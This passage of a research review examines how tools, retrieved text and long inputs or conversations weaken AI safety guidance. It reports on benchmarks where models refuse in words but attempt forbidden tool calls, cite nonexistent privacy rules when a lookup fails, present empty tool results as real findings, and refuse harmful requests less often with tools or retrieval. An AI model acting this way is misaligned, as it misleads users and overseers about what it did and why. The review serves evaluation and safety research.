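Tools can also undermine guidance by supplying false information. *Sell Me This Stock* tests eight models in 23-turn conversations about investments, running each conversation once with clean tool data and once with corrupted data. With the corrupted data, the models recommended investments that did not match the customer's stated risk tolerance in 65% to 99% of turns. A standard measure of recommendation quality barely changed, because it scores whether a recommendation is relevant, not whether it suits the customer.

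Noticing the false data did not make the advice safer. Claude Sonnet detected something wrong in about 2% of turns but did not change its recommendations. The researchers then added a cross-check that flagged the corruption in 99% to 100% of turns on one leading model, but the model continued to base its advice on the false data, and overall suitability did not improve.

The models also described high-risk stocks in reassuring language, at rates from 14% for Qwen2.5-7B to 69% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is worse than omitting a warning, because it tells a customer who needs to hear about a risk that the investment is safe. Corrupting only the current turn produced 95% of the violations, so the problem did not depend on bad data building up over the conversation.

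The test shows one way a tool could remove a warning that the model would otherwise have given. A model asked about ibuprofen and warfarin without tools relies on its training, which very likely covered the bleeding risk. If a faulty checker reports no interaction, the model may repeat that instead. The override rate that Yang and colleagues measured for false web search results suggests this is a realistic concern, at least for factual answers. Both versions of the test used tools, so it doesn't show that accurate tools weaken guidance.

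### Refusals of harmful requests

The best-controlled evidence on tools is about refusals. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 multimodal models, which read images as well as text, on three sets of harmful requests, with an image accompanying each request. They ran every model with and without four tools, which could enlarge part of the image, label its contents, read any text in it, or run code on it. An LLM judge decided whether the model had refused, and it agreed with human raters on 97 of 100 sampled answers.

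All 11 models had higher rates of failing to refuse with tools than without them, on all three sets of requests. The average increase was 5.7 percentage points. GPT-5.4 had the smallest increase, from 14.6% to 16.8%, and GLM-5V-Turbo had the largest, from 38.7% to 51.3%. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6, which refused most reliably without tools, rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. Google's own tool-using version of Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers tested separately, failed to refuse 48.2% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary version.

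Takehi and colleagues found a similar increase with short and detailed instructions (3.8 and 4.2 points across five proprietary models), so the wording of the prompt does not explain it. In another test, they gave the models only the zoom tool and sometimes had it return the original image unchanged. The failure rate was about 34% either way, so using a tool seems to matter more than what the tool returns.

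The researchers also found that the more tool calls a model made, the more likely it was to comply with requests it had refused without tools. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because they did not assign the number of calls at random. A model that recognises a harmful request immediately can refuse without calling any tools, so answers with no calls may be the easy cases. In a separate experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers repeated the original request and image just before the final answer, and failures fell by an average of 7.6%.

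Takehi and colleagues took the requests that a model refused both with and without tools, and compared how the two answers began. Without tools, 25.8% opened with a statement about safety. With tools, only 10.3% did, and 52.3% opened with a description of the image. Safety statements were therefore less prominent with tools, but the researchers classified only the openings, so some may have appeared later in the answers. The result is also only indirect evidence about warnings, because the requests were harmful, and explaining a refusal to help someone pick a lock is different from warning a patient about bleeding.

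The alprazolam answers in *IatroBench* showed that refusals and warnings can vary independently, so a lower refusal rate doesn't imply a lower warning rate. Takehi and colleagues' results make it plausible that tools also affect warnings, but the researchers didn't measure that effect.

### What models say and what they do

A model that refuses a request in words may still try to carry it out with tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models with simulated tools in six regulated fields, including medicines, finance and law. Fulfilling the requests required access to forbidden data, and some requests used known techniques for getting around safety training. The study used fixed rules to detect attempted forbidden tool calls and a text search to detect refusals in the model's final message. It tested each request under neutral instructions, instructions that stressed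 safety, and instructions that encouraged tool use.

GPT-5.2 was the model that most often refused in its final message but also attempted a forbidden tool call. It did this in 21% of interactions under neutral instructions, 28% when the instructions encouraged tool use, and 7% when they stressed safety. The rate never exceeded 9% for any of the other five models. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals came with a forbidden call. Even under the safety instructions, the six models produced 219 such cases, almost half of them in the legal scenarios.

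If an assistant warns the woman not to take ibuprofen with warfarin but also orders the ibuprofen for her, a scorer who reads only the message will record that it kept the warning. Scoring the visible text is enough for models that only give advice, but an evaluator also has to check what a model did if it can act.

Cartagena and Teixeira's results also show that a model can score well partly because it rarely calls its tools. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of interactions, while the other models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of interactions. Among interactions with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden ones only 11% to 24% of the time. Retention can mislead in the same way. A model that rarely calls the interaction checker will keep nearly all its warnings, because it gives most of its answers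 "with the tool" without calling it. Evaluators should therefore report retention separately for answers in which the model called the tool.

Every model in the benchmark had tools, so it compares what models say with what they do and can't show how tools affect refusals in general. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, cites a study by Yu, Carroll and Bentley that compares models with and without tools. According to Singh, the study found that models with tools violate safety rules they follow when they can only write text. Like the benchmark, the study provides evidence about harmful actions, not warnings.

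### When a tool returns nothing

Singh's own experiment tested the opposite failure, in which a model is too restrictive and gives a false reason. She gave four models ordinary office requests, such as looking up an account balance or a patient's allergies, and made every tool return an empty or broken result. Instead of saying that the lookup had failed, a model sometimes claimed that a privacy or security rule prevented it from sharing the information, although neither its instructions nor the tool descriptions contained a rule against that lookup.

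Under neutral instructions, this happened in one of 396 usable answers (0.25%). When Singh added a standing instruction to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted or confidential information, it happened in 15 of 380 (3.95%).

| Model | Neutral instructions | Safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 4.0% |
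| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 3.1% |

The rate was higher for medical records than overall. Nine of the 15 answers that cited a nonexistent rule involved the medical records tool, which only two of the 30 requests used. With four models and four kinds of failure, those two requests produced at most 32 answers, so at least 28% of them cited a nonexistent rule.

Calling these rules invented is a little harsh, because the added instruction told the models not to share confidential information, and a medical record usually is confidential. But the explanation was false, because the record had not arrived and there was nothing to withhold. Someone who needed to know about an allergy would conclude that the system was protecting the information, when the lookup had failed and was worth retrying. All four models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

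Models more often treated the empty or broken result as a real finding, which may be the greater danger for safety guidance. They did so in 56.6% of answers under neutral instructions. Singh calls this fabrication, but her definition is broad. One of her examples says only that there seems to be no profile data for a user, which is a reasonable reading of a blank data field. Even that reading could be dangerous in a drug interaction check. If the checker fails silently and the model reports that it found no interactions, the woman may take the ibuprofen. Singh did not test drug interactions, so her results don't show how often models would make this mistake when they already have information about the risk.

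### Which results are about warnings

Only *PatientAgentBench* scores missing cautions directly, but it has no tool-free version, so it can't show whether tools caused them. The breast cancer study compares models with and without tools, but it measures the completeness and correctness of treatment plans, and the direction of the effect varies by model. *Sell Me This Stock* is relevant to warnings because it found reassuring descriptions of risky stocks, though only when the data was false. The empty results Singh reports could also hide a needed warning, while the invented privacy rules she reports are a form of refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira's results concern only refusals and forbidden actions, as do nearly all of Takehi and colleagues'. The exception is the decline in opening safety statements that Takehi and colleagues found, which is a reason to run the same paired comparison on ordinary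 medical, financial and legal questions.

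## Does retrieved text weaken safety guidance?

A drug label in the context can supply a caution that the model would otherwise leave out. It can also make a question look settled when the user hasn't given enough information to answer it. The evidence for both effects is indirect, because the researchers scored dosing decisions, conclusions from clinical trials, multiple-choice answers and refusals, and did not compare the same warnings with and without the retrieved text.

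### Dosing questions with and without the label

DoseBench (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Can I Take Another Dose?*) is closest to everyday use. It has 230 questions about acetaminophen (paracetamol) and ibuprofen, 145 of them from Reddit. Two annotators checked each question against dosing rules from US drug labels. They marked it YES if the rules allow the dose, NO if the rules prohibit it, and AMBIGUOUS if the question leaves out something that could change the answer or calls for clinical judgement. For example, one person asks about taking another 500 mg of paracetamol because the first 500 mg didn't help, but doesn't say when they took it.

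Eight models answered each question five times, and the most common answer counted. In the standard condition, the models saw only the question and instructions, including one to choose AMBIGUOUS when they lacked the information to decide. In the other conditions, the researchers added a sheet of drug facts with dosing limits and warnings, a one-sentence checklist, or both. The checklist reminded the models to consider the strength, earlier doses, timing, the 24-hour total and any missing information. Every question came with the same sheet, so the test shows how models use supplied text, not how well they find it.

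Accuracy is the share of all 230 answers that match the annotators' label. The *false approval rate* is the share of the 114 NO questions that a model answers with YES, so it measures commission errors. *AMBIGUOUS recall* is the share of the 42 AMBIGUOUS questions that the model identifies as ambiguous. None of these metrics measures warnings or refusals. AMBIGUOUS recall is the most relevant to safety guidance, because an answer such as "that depends on when you took the last dose" tells people what to check before they take more.

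The results for GPT-5.4-mini show how these measures can move in different directions. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| GPT-5.4-mini | Question only | Drug facts | Checklist | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 230 | 143 (62.2%) | 151 (65.7%) | 71 (30.9%) | 139 (60.4%) |
| Prohibited doses approved, out of 114 | 26 (22.8%) | 33 (28.9%) | 0 (0%) | 17 (14.9%) |
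| Ambiguous questions recognised, out of 42 | 29 (69.0%) | 14 (33.3%) | 40 (95.2%) | 30 (71.4%) |

With the drug facts, the model got eight more questions right overall. It gained 23 correct answers on the 188 questions with a definite answer and lost 15 on the ambiguous ones. But it recognised only about half as many cases where it should have asked for more information.

GPT-5.4-mini kept this behaviour in at most 14 of 29 cases (48%). The exact figure is unknown because Kousar and colleagues report only totals. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, because McNemar's statistic for these totals is at least 5.5 however the two sets of answers overlap. But this was the largest fall among the eight models, so it isn't typical.

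The drug facts raised accuracy in all eight models, by a median of 3.7 percentage points. AMBIGUOUS recall fell in six models and rose in two, with a median change of −13.1 points. GPT-5.6-terra, a newer model, had the largest gain in accuracy, from 54.8% to 67.0%, but the number of ambiguous questions it recognised fell from 33 to 28. The false approval rate rose in three models, fell in three and stayed the same in two, so giving models the dose limits did not reliably stop them from approving doses above those limits.

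The checklist had nearly the opposite effect. It contained no information about the drugs, yet all eight models approved fewer prohibited doses and recognised more ambiguous questions. Much of this extra caution was over-refusal, and accuracy fell in four of the models. GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but it was right on only 31 of the 188 questions with a definite answer, and its overall accuracy was lower than if it had always said YES.

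Combining the two worked better for most models. Compared with the question alone, accuracy rose in seven of the eight models and false approvals fell in seven. AMBIGUOUS recall still fell in five. A reminder to look for missing information therefore seems to offset some of the label's side effects.

The benchmark has only 42 ambiguous questions, and the researchers ran both GPT-5 models with reasoning turned off, which may have made it harder for the models to work through several doses. The benchmark also assumes a healthy adult unless the question says otherwise and leaves out interactions with prescription drugs, so it can't show whether a label would help or hurt the woman who takes warfarin.

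The benchmark also shows that an answer can include a caution and still give unsafe advice. In the standard condition, GPT-4o-mini approved taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day, because the daily total stayed within 4,000 mg. But each dose was twice the benchmark's single-dose limit. The answer added that people with liver problems should consult a professional first, so a scorer looking only for a warning would have given it credit.

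### False evidence

The drug facts in DoseBench were accurate, but in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested what models do with medical evidence that is obviously wrong. They began with 203 questions based on reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of clinical trials. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same when one treatment is compared with another, and comes with reports of the relevant trials.

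To build their dataset, MedCounterFact, the researchers had GPT-5 mini replace the treatment's name throughout the question and the reports, leaving everything else unchanged. They used four kinds of replacement: made-up words such as "blirbex", real treatments that were usually for other conditions, everyday objects such as a bowling ball, and toxic or illegal substances. If an overdose of a substance can kill, they added "toxic dose" to its name. They removed three cases that GPT-5 mini had refused to write, which left 809 altered questions, 200 of them about toxic substances.

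Nine models answered the questions with and without the reports, and could always choose "uncertain". The main measure was the *evidence adherence rate*, the share of answers that match the conclusion of the original review. For example, if heroin replaces a blood-pressure drug in the reports, a model adheres to the evidence when it says heroin has the original drug's benefits. A high rate is therefore alarming when a poison has replaced the treatment, though it is desirable when the treatment is real.

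Without the reports, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. With the reports, they gave much the same answers for all the treatments, including the toxic substances. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher for altered treatments than for real ones. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and training in step-by-step reasoning or on medical text made little difference.

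The reasoning that models wrote before answering rarely showed that they had noticed the problem. Mo and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify this reasoning, and it found no sign of awareness or hesitation in up to 80% of cases with toxic substances and trial reports. Some models noticed something odd but explained it away, such as one that suggested a "SIM card" might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. In one of the rare open objections, a model pointed out that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment and questioned the article's reliability.

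The results are weaker evidence that text *removes* warnings, because the models seldom gave warnings without it. Given only the question, they often answered "uncertain" about toxic substances because the evidence was insufficient, without saying the substance was poisonous. The reports mainly removed that uncertainty. In OLMo-3-7B, they cut the probability of an "uncertain" answer to almost zero before the model had written anything.

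Mo and colleagues also examined how one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, represented the word "toaster" when toasters replaced the treatment in trial reports. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell everyday objects from real treatments. After about six mentions in the altered reports, the probe consistently classified "toaster" as a treatment. This didn't happen when the researchers scattered the word through random sentences from other trials, so medical context alone doesn't explain the change.

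The researchers interpret this as the context overwriting the model's knowledge of toasters. But the altered reports use "toaster" as the name of a treatment, and a model has to represent that use to follow the text. This could explain the result even if the model retains the information that toasters don't treat anything. The result is also based on one word in one model.

### How faithful should a model be?

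Mo and colleagues argue that a healthcare provider would question such evidence, and that current models give too much weight to faithfulness to the supplied text and too little to safety. They leave open where the boundary between the two should be. Two simple remedies, flagging suspicious evidence and having the model answer from its own knowledge first, helped only slightly in the two small models they tested. They conclude that the solution probably has to come from training.

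Developers have good reasons to want medical models to be faithful to retrieved text. They add retrieval because a model's memory can be wrong or out of date, and because a doctor can check a cited trial more easily than an unsupported claim. A drug approved after a model's training is as unfamiliar to that model as "blirbex", so a model that rejected unfamiliar treatments would be useless for new ones. Rejecting every treatment known as a poison would also be unsafe, because doctors prescribe warfarin, which was first sold to kill rats.

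These reasons don't justify a model accepting a bowling ball or a toxic dose without comment. A better defence is that the questions ask what the outcome was "given these studies", so a model that answers "higher" may be describing the altered reports correctly. Ideally, it would also say that the substance is dangerous and the reports can't be right.

Such an answer gets no credit in the evidence adherence rate, because each response gets only one of four labels. The classified reasoning suggests that few models would have given one anyway. I think it's defensible for a model to follow the evidence, but not to leave out the warning.

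### Evidence quality and dangerous errors

Real retrieved text is rarely perfect or absurd. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares retrieved text of several quality levels. The researchers used their SaFE-Scale framework to test 34 models, which they ran themselves, on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options were dangerous, so the study measures harmful choices, not warnings or refusals.

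A *high-risk error* is a wrong answer that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement. *Dangerous overconfidence* is a risky wrong answer that the model gives consistently when asked the same question repeatedly. The table shows averages across the 34 models.

| What the model saw | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
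| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Clean evidence plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Context filled with retrieved passages | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

Clinicians wrote the clean evidence knowing the correct answer, so the results with it show the most that good text could achieve. It cut high-risk errors by more than three quarters, and all 34 models improved. The models became safer by making fewer errors of every kind. The share of errors that were high-risk barely changed, from about 45% with the question alone to about 44% with clean evidence.

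Ordinary retrieval helped much less. Standard retrieval took passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, in a single search, while agentic retrieval searched and reasoned in several steps and gave the model a structured report. Models were more accurate with the report than with the standard passages, but they were slightly more likely to make high-risk errors and clearly more likely to be dangerously overconfident. Dangerous overconfidence rose in 18 models and fell in 14, compared with answering from the question alone.

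The difference in high-risk errors between the two kinds of retrieval is only 0.7 percentage points, or between one and two questions out of 200. Every model also received the same report for a given question, so one misleading report could have led many models to the same wrong option. The 34 models are therefore not independent tests of agentic retrieval. The gap in overconfidence is larger, at four or five questions, but the shared reports make it less reliable too.

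Adding one distracting sentence to the clean evidence lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and raised high-risk errors from 2.6% to 3.5%. Filling the context with retrieved passages was no substitute for better evidence. It barely changed accuracy and took 50% longer than asking the question alone, though high-risk errors fell slightly. But a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether a model gives warnings, so a model could improve on all these measures and still omit warnings from its written answers.

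### Retrieval and refusals

Three further studies concern harmful requests, and measure refusals or the harmfulness of the answers instead of warnings.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five small models, including GPT-4o-mini, with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with web search. On two sets of harmful requests, the models refused an average of 97% and 84% without retrieval, but only 80% and 63% with Wikipedia. Retrieval also improved their answers to factual questions.

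Yu and colleagues describe a steady decline as access to outside sources widens, but for these requests nearly all of the decline came with the first step, adding Wikipedia. Two web search systems averaged 78% and 83% on the first set and 61% and 60% on the second, close to the results with Wikipedia. Safety instructions raised the averages to between 85% and 87% on the first set and between 70% and 75% on the second but, as the researchers report, did not solve the problem.

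Giving a model a search system changes several things at once, including its instructions, its ability to choose searches and the pages it reads. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) separated these effects in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* by choosing the pages themselves. They matched 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and rated each page's relevance and whether it opposed or supported the harmful act. GPT-4o then scored the answers of eight open-weight models from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

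| What the model received | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Request only | 1.80 |
| Relevant page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Relevant page fetched with a tool | 2.66 |
| Relevant page fetched in an earlier turn | 2.44 |
| Relevant page that opposes the act, fetched with a tool | 2.25 |
| Irrelevant page fetched with a tool | 1.72 |

Most of the increase appeared when the researchers pasted in a relevant page. Having the model fetch the page with a tool added a little more, but this extra increase disappeared when the page was fetched before the harmful request. Fetching an irrelevant page with the same tool caused no increase. Takehi and colleagues found the reverse with images, where using the zoom tool seemed to matter more than what it returned. The two studies used different models and tools, so neither result is likely to hold for all models and tools.

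Even pages with safety warnings and counterarguments made answers more harmful, by an average of 25% compared with no page. The harmful details in these answers were often absent from the page, and the answers were closer to what the model could produce without its safeguards than to the page. When the researchers hid the words that identified the topic, the models went back to refusing, although the page still opposed the act. Nawal and colleagues conclude that a relevant page activates knowledge the model already has, and that the harmful content comes from the model rather than the page.

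The effect was much smaller in some better-protected models. Opposing pages raised the score by 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, compared with 0.45 for the open-weight models. They raised it by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models. Pages that oppose an act also differ from supportive pages in length, source and wording, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the warnings. The off-topic control is stronger evidence that relevance matters.

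A warning on the page may not change what the model does, but the researchers didn't record whether the answers repeated the warnings. On a legitimate question, the same activation could be useful. A page about ibuprofen and bleeding might make a model more likely to mention a risk it already knows about, even if the page doesn't mention warfarin.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, the same team (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) also tested whether models choose to retrieve anything at all. They gave seven open-weight models 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a relevant page. As a control, they asked the models to summarise the same pages. The models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of the harmless requests and 8% to 90% of the harmful ones, so the lower rates were due to the harmful requests and not trouble with the tool.

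After fetching a page for a harmful request, the models gave a harmful answer 74.5% of the time on average. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, yet 67.2% of all its answers were harmful, and it wrote nearly all of those without the page. Across the models, about a third of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira observed a similar mismatch between models' written responses and their actions.

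Nawal and colleagues also varied the parts of each request. Replacing the requested action with a neutral one changed the rate of tool calls by 19 points on average, compared with 8 points for replacing the topic. This is another reason not to apply refusal results directly to health advice, because a question about how much paracetamol is dangerous may share its topic with a harmful request, but the person asking wants something different.

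### When text adds a warning and when it removes one

Retrieval helps the woman with the sore knee most if the model receives the part of the label that mentions blood thinners. The results with clean evidence suggest that models use directly relevant text well, and some systems try to provide it by extracting the relevant sentences from guidelines. With a good label, the model could then give a warning that was missing from its plain answer. Measuring retention alone would miss that gain.

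False or falsely reassuring text is the clearest danger. MedCounterFact gives good reason to think that a model will repeat a page's false claim that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. Corrupted market data had a similar effect on investment advice. Problems less obvious than a poison in a clinical trial can also cause harm. In SaFE-Scale, a single distracting sentence increased high-risk errors.

The effect is harder to predict when the retrieved text is accurate but omits the relevant warning. Suppose the search returns only the dosage section of the ibuprofen label. Nothing in it contradicts the warning about warfarin, so the model could still give that warning. DoseBench suggests that it might not, because accurate dosing facts made most models more likely to give a definite answer when they should have held back. Those cases differ from this one, though, because the information was missing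 from the question rather than from the retrieved text.

A paired test could settle this by giving models the woman's question with no label, with the full label, and with the same label minus the caution about blood thinners. If models warned her less often with the shortened label than with no label, the missing caution would have led them to drop the warning. This would be difficult to catch in practice, because a fact-checker would find nothing false in the shortened label, and a judge comparing the answer with the label would find the answer faithful.

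## Do long inputs and long conversations weaken safety guidance?

"Long" can mean three things. The woman's question about ibuprofen may come at the end of a long medical record, late in a conversation, or months after she mentioned her warfarin in a different conversation. A model could handle one well and another badly, because a long record surrounds the question with other text, a long conversation gives her chances to push back, and an earlier conversation helps only if the model looks up what she said.

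Most of the evidence on long inputs is about harmful requests. In longer conversations, advice often becomes more dangerous even when the answers still include warnings. The clearest failures to tailor guidance to the user occur when the model has to recall or look up personal facts.

### More text in one input

In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 risky requests, adding web documents on the same subject that averaged 5,424 words. Crowd workers wrote the requests to provoke unsafe answers on topics such as illegal activity, bias and physical harm. An LLM judge marked each answer as safe or unsafe, so the benchmark measures harmful content, not missing warnings. A model could pass by refusing or by giving a safe answer.

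Every model scored lower with the documents than with the request alone, but the scoring rule widened the gap. Each model answered twice with the documents, once with the request before the text and once with it after, and passed only if both answers were safe. It needed just one safe answer when given the request alone. GPT-4o answered 73.7% of the requests alone safely. If the documents made no difference and the two long answers were independent, both would be safe in 0.737 × 0.737 = 54.3% of cases. GPT-4o scored 40.4% with the documents, which is below the range of 54.3% to 73.7% that would be consistent with no effect.

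| Model | Request only | Lowest score expected if documents had no effect | With documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 59.1% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 55.1% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 44.7% | 20.0% | 20.1% |

The rule could explain the whole fall for Mixtral and most of it for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but less than a third for Llama 3.1 8B. Lu and colleagues also found that answers were less safe when the input was longer and when the documents were relevant to the request. Nawal and colleagues found a similar effect of relevance, so length is only part of the problem. All 16 models are now old, and a medical record can be many times longer than these documents.

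Later in 2025, in *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues tested inputs of up to 200,000 tokens and, for one model, 800,000. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives models simulated tools and asks them to carry out harmful or harmless tasks. They padded the input with random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles or descriptions of other tasks. They measured how often each model refused and how much of the task it completed, but not whether it gave warnings.

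GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40% when 200,000 random tokens followed the task. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract gives a rate of about 10% with 200,000 tokens, while the results section reports that the rate halved, which would leave it at about 40%. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length the researchers tried.

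The models also became less able to do the tasks, so neither shift looks like a simple change in caution. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Grok refused fewer harmful tasks, but it rarely completed them. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals.

A test of warnings would face the same difficulty. If a model has lost track of the question and responds to the woman with a summary of her medical history, it will leave out the bleeding warning along with the rest of the answer. An evaluator should therefore check whether the long-input answer still addresses the question, and report retention of the warning separately for the answers that do.

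The harshest test conditions were also unlike a medical record. GPT-4.1-nano did better with ordinary prose than with random tokens. Both it and Grok 4 Fast did better when the padding came before the task, where a record would be if the question came last. But safety guidance can also fail without a long input. In the ChatGPT Health study, a set of normal blood results was enough to make the crisis banner disappear.

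### More turns

*RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the length of a medical consultation was related to errors. It used 2,443 simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, each with a contraindication or drug interaction that might only be implied. The model then had to choose between a suitable drug, a drug that treats the problem but is unsafe for this patient, and a drug unrelated to the problem. The benchmark scores only this choice and gives no credit for warnings or refusals.

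Eight models averaged 44.2% on contraindications and 28.2% on interactions. Random guessing would score 33.3%. Only DeepSeek-R1 beat that on interactions, with 38.1%, so the other seven seem to have favored the effective but unsafe drug.

Accuracy on contraindications was not significantly linked to conversation length or the number of rounds. For interactions, Zhao and colleagues report a significant difference in the number of rounds (p = 0.008), but they don't say in their discussion whether models did better or worse in longer conversations. They also compared different conversations instead of lengthening the same ones, so the cases that took more rounds may have been harder.

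*TAF-MED* tested eight models on 500 scripts of three user messages each, with tools turned off. The messages were written in advance and stayed the same whatever the model answered. In the first message, a user who wants to self-treat describes a serious problem, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, and asks for help with medication. The next two messages pursue the same plan in different ways. GPT-4o judged whether each answer gave guidance that would help the user carry out the plan.

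| Model | Unsafe, first answer | Unsafe, second answer | Unsafe, third answer | Turned unsafe after a safe start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 40.4% | 21.4% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 52.0% | 34.6% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 79.5% |
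| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 73.4% | 71.0% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 96.2% |
| All 4,000 conversations | 26.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% | 61.4% |

These figures don't show that warnings disappeared. An answer counts as unsafe if it confirms a drug, gives a dose, suggests a workable substitute or helps the user obtain the medicine, even if it also tells them to go to hospital immediately. The researchers describe three recurring patterns, one of which is an emergency warning given alongside usable instructions.

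The labels seem reliable. Two doctors reviewed 400 of the conversations, and GPT-4o's labels matched their final labels for 94.3% of the answers. GPT-4o's labels were slightly too lenient. Of the conversations in this sample that started safely, 54.7% later turned unsafe according to GPT-4o's labels, compared with 60.1% according to the doctors' labels.

In *TAF-MED*, what the user asks seems to matter more than how many turns have passed. Among conversations that started safely, the rate of unsafe second answers ranged from 21.5% to 79.9% depending on the type of follow-up. The unsafe rate then fell by about ten points after the second turn, and 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second answer had a safe third one. If every extra turn made models less cautious, the third answers would have been the worst. A stronger test would send each follow-up as an opening message with the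 same symptoms and stated plan, but *TAF-MED* has no such control.

A low unsafe rate also doesn't guarantee a good answer. *TAF-MED* would probably mark the alprazolam tapering schedule as unsafe, whereas *IatroBench* counted withholding it as harm. The stricter rule is easier to defend in *TAF-MED* because its scenarios describe conditions that need professional care. But the benchmark doesn't score helpfulness, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

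*MedPRESS* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models can keep their warnings under pressure while their advice gets worse. Its simulated patients defend unsafe medical beliefs over several turns. An LLM judge labeled 121,207 answers unsafe and explained each label. In nearly all of these explanations, the judge said that the answer validated the belief, supported it or made it seem reasonable. Most didn't describe a simple omission of warnings. Many of the answers mentioned the risk or recommended a professional, then gave the patient a way to go ahead anyway. The judge was looking for agreement with the belief, so its explanations may understate how often warnings were missing.

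A model could therefore have perfect retention and still end a conversation with dangerous advice. Suppose the woman replies that her friend takes both drugs without trouble. The model might repeat its warning about bleeding and then add that a few days of ibuprofen should be fine. Evaluators of long conversations need to record the final recommendation as well as the warning.

### Standing rules in long sessions

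Developers often give a model standing rules at the start of a session, which could include a rule to give warnings. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether models keep following such rules. In 4,416 simulated sessions, 12 models helped an engineer find a fault in a web application. In the second turn, they read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Between turn 5 and turn 25, the engineer asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against each rule. The rules were unrelated to safety, and the study did not measure warnings or refusals.

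Five of the rules prohibited an action and three required one. The pattern is clearest in the results for Mistral Large 3. Each percentage comes from 30 sessions.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't use bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| Don't use code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| Don't use headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Don't use the first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
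| Don't use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Start with a status label | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |

The paper's headline result is that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% to 33% between turns 5 and 16, while compliance with rules requiring an action stayed at 100%. The table shows that the 73% and 33% figures cover only the rule against bullet points. Code blocks also became more common, but Mistral almost never broke two of the other prohibitions.

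Other models fit the pattern less well. Gamage recorded results for each rule for only four of the 12 models. Qwen 3.5 also used more bullet points as sessions got longer, but it included the audit tag in less than half of its reports at every length. Nemotron 120B included the incident number more often as sessions got longer, going from 37% at turn 5 to 100% at turn 25. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule only twice in 363 sessions.

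The statistics also support a narrower claim than the headline one. Gamage reports a very small p-value for Mistral (below 10⁻³³), but it comes from a test of whether the model more often broke the rules to refrain overall. The test of whether those rules weakened *faster* as the session went on gave p = 0.040, which is much weaker evidence.

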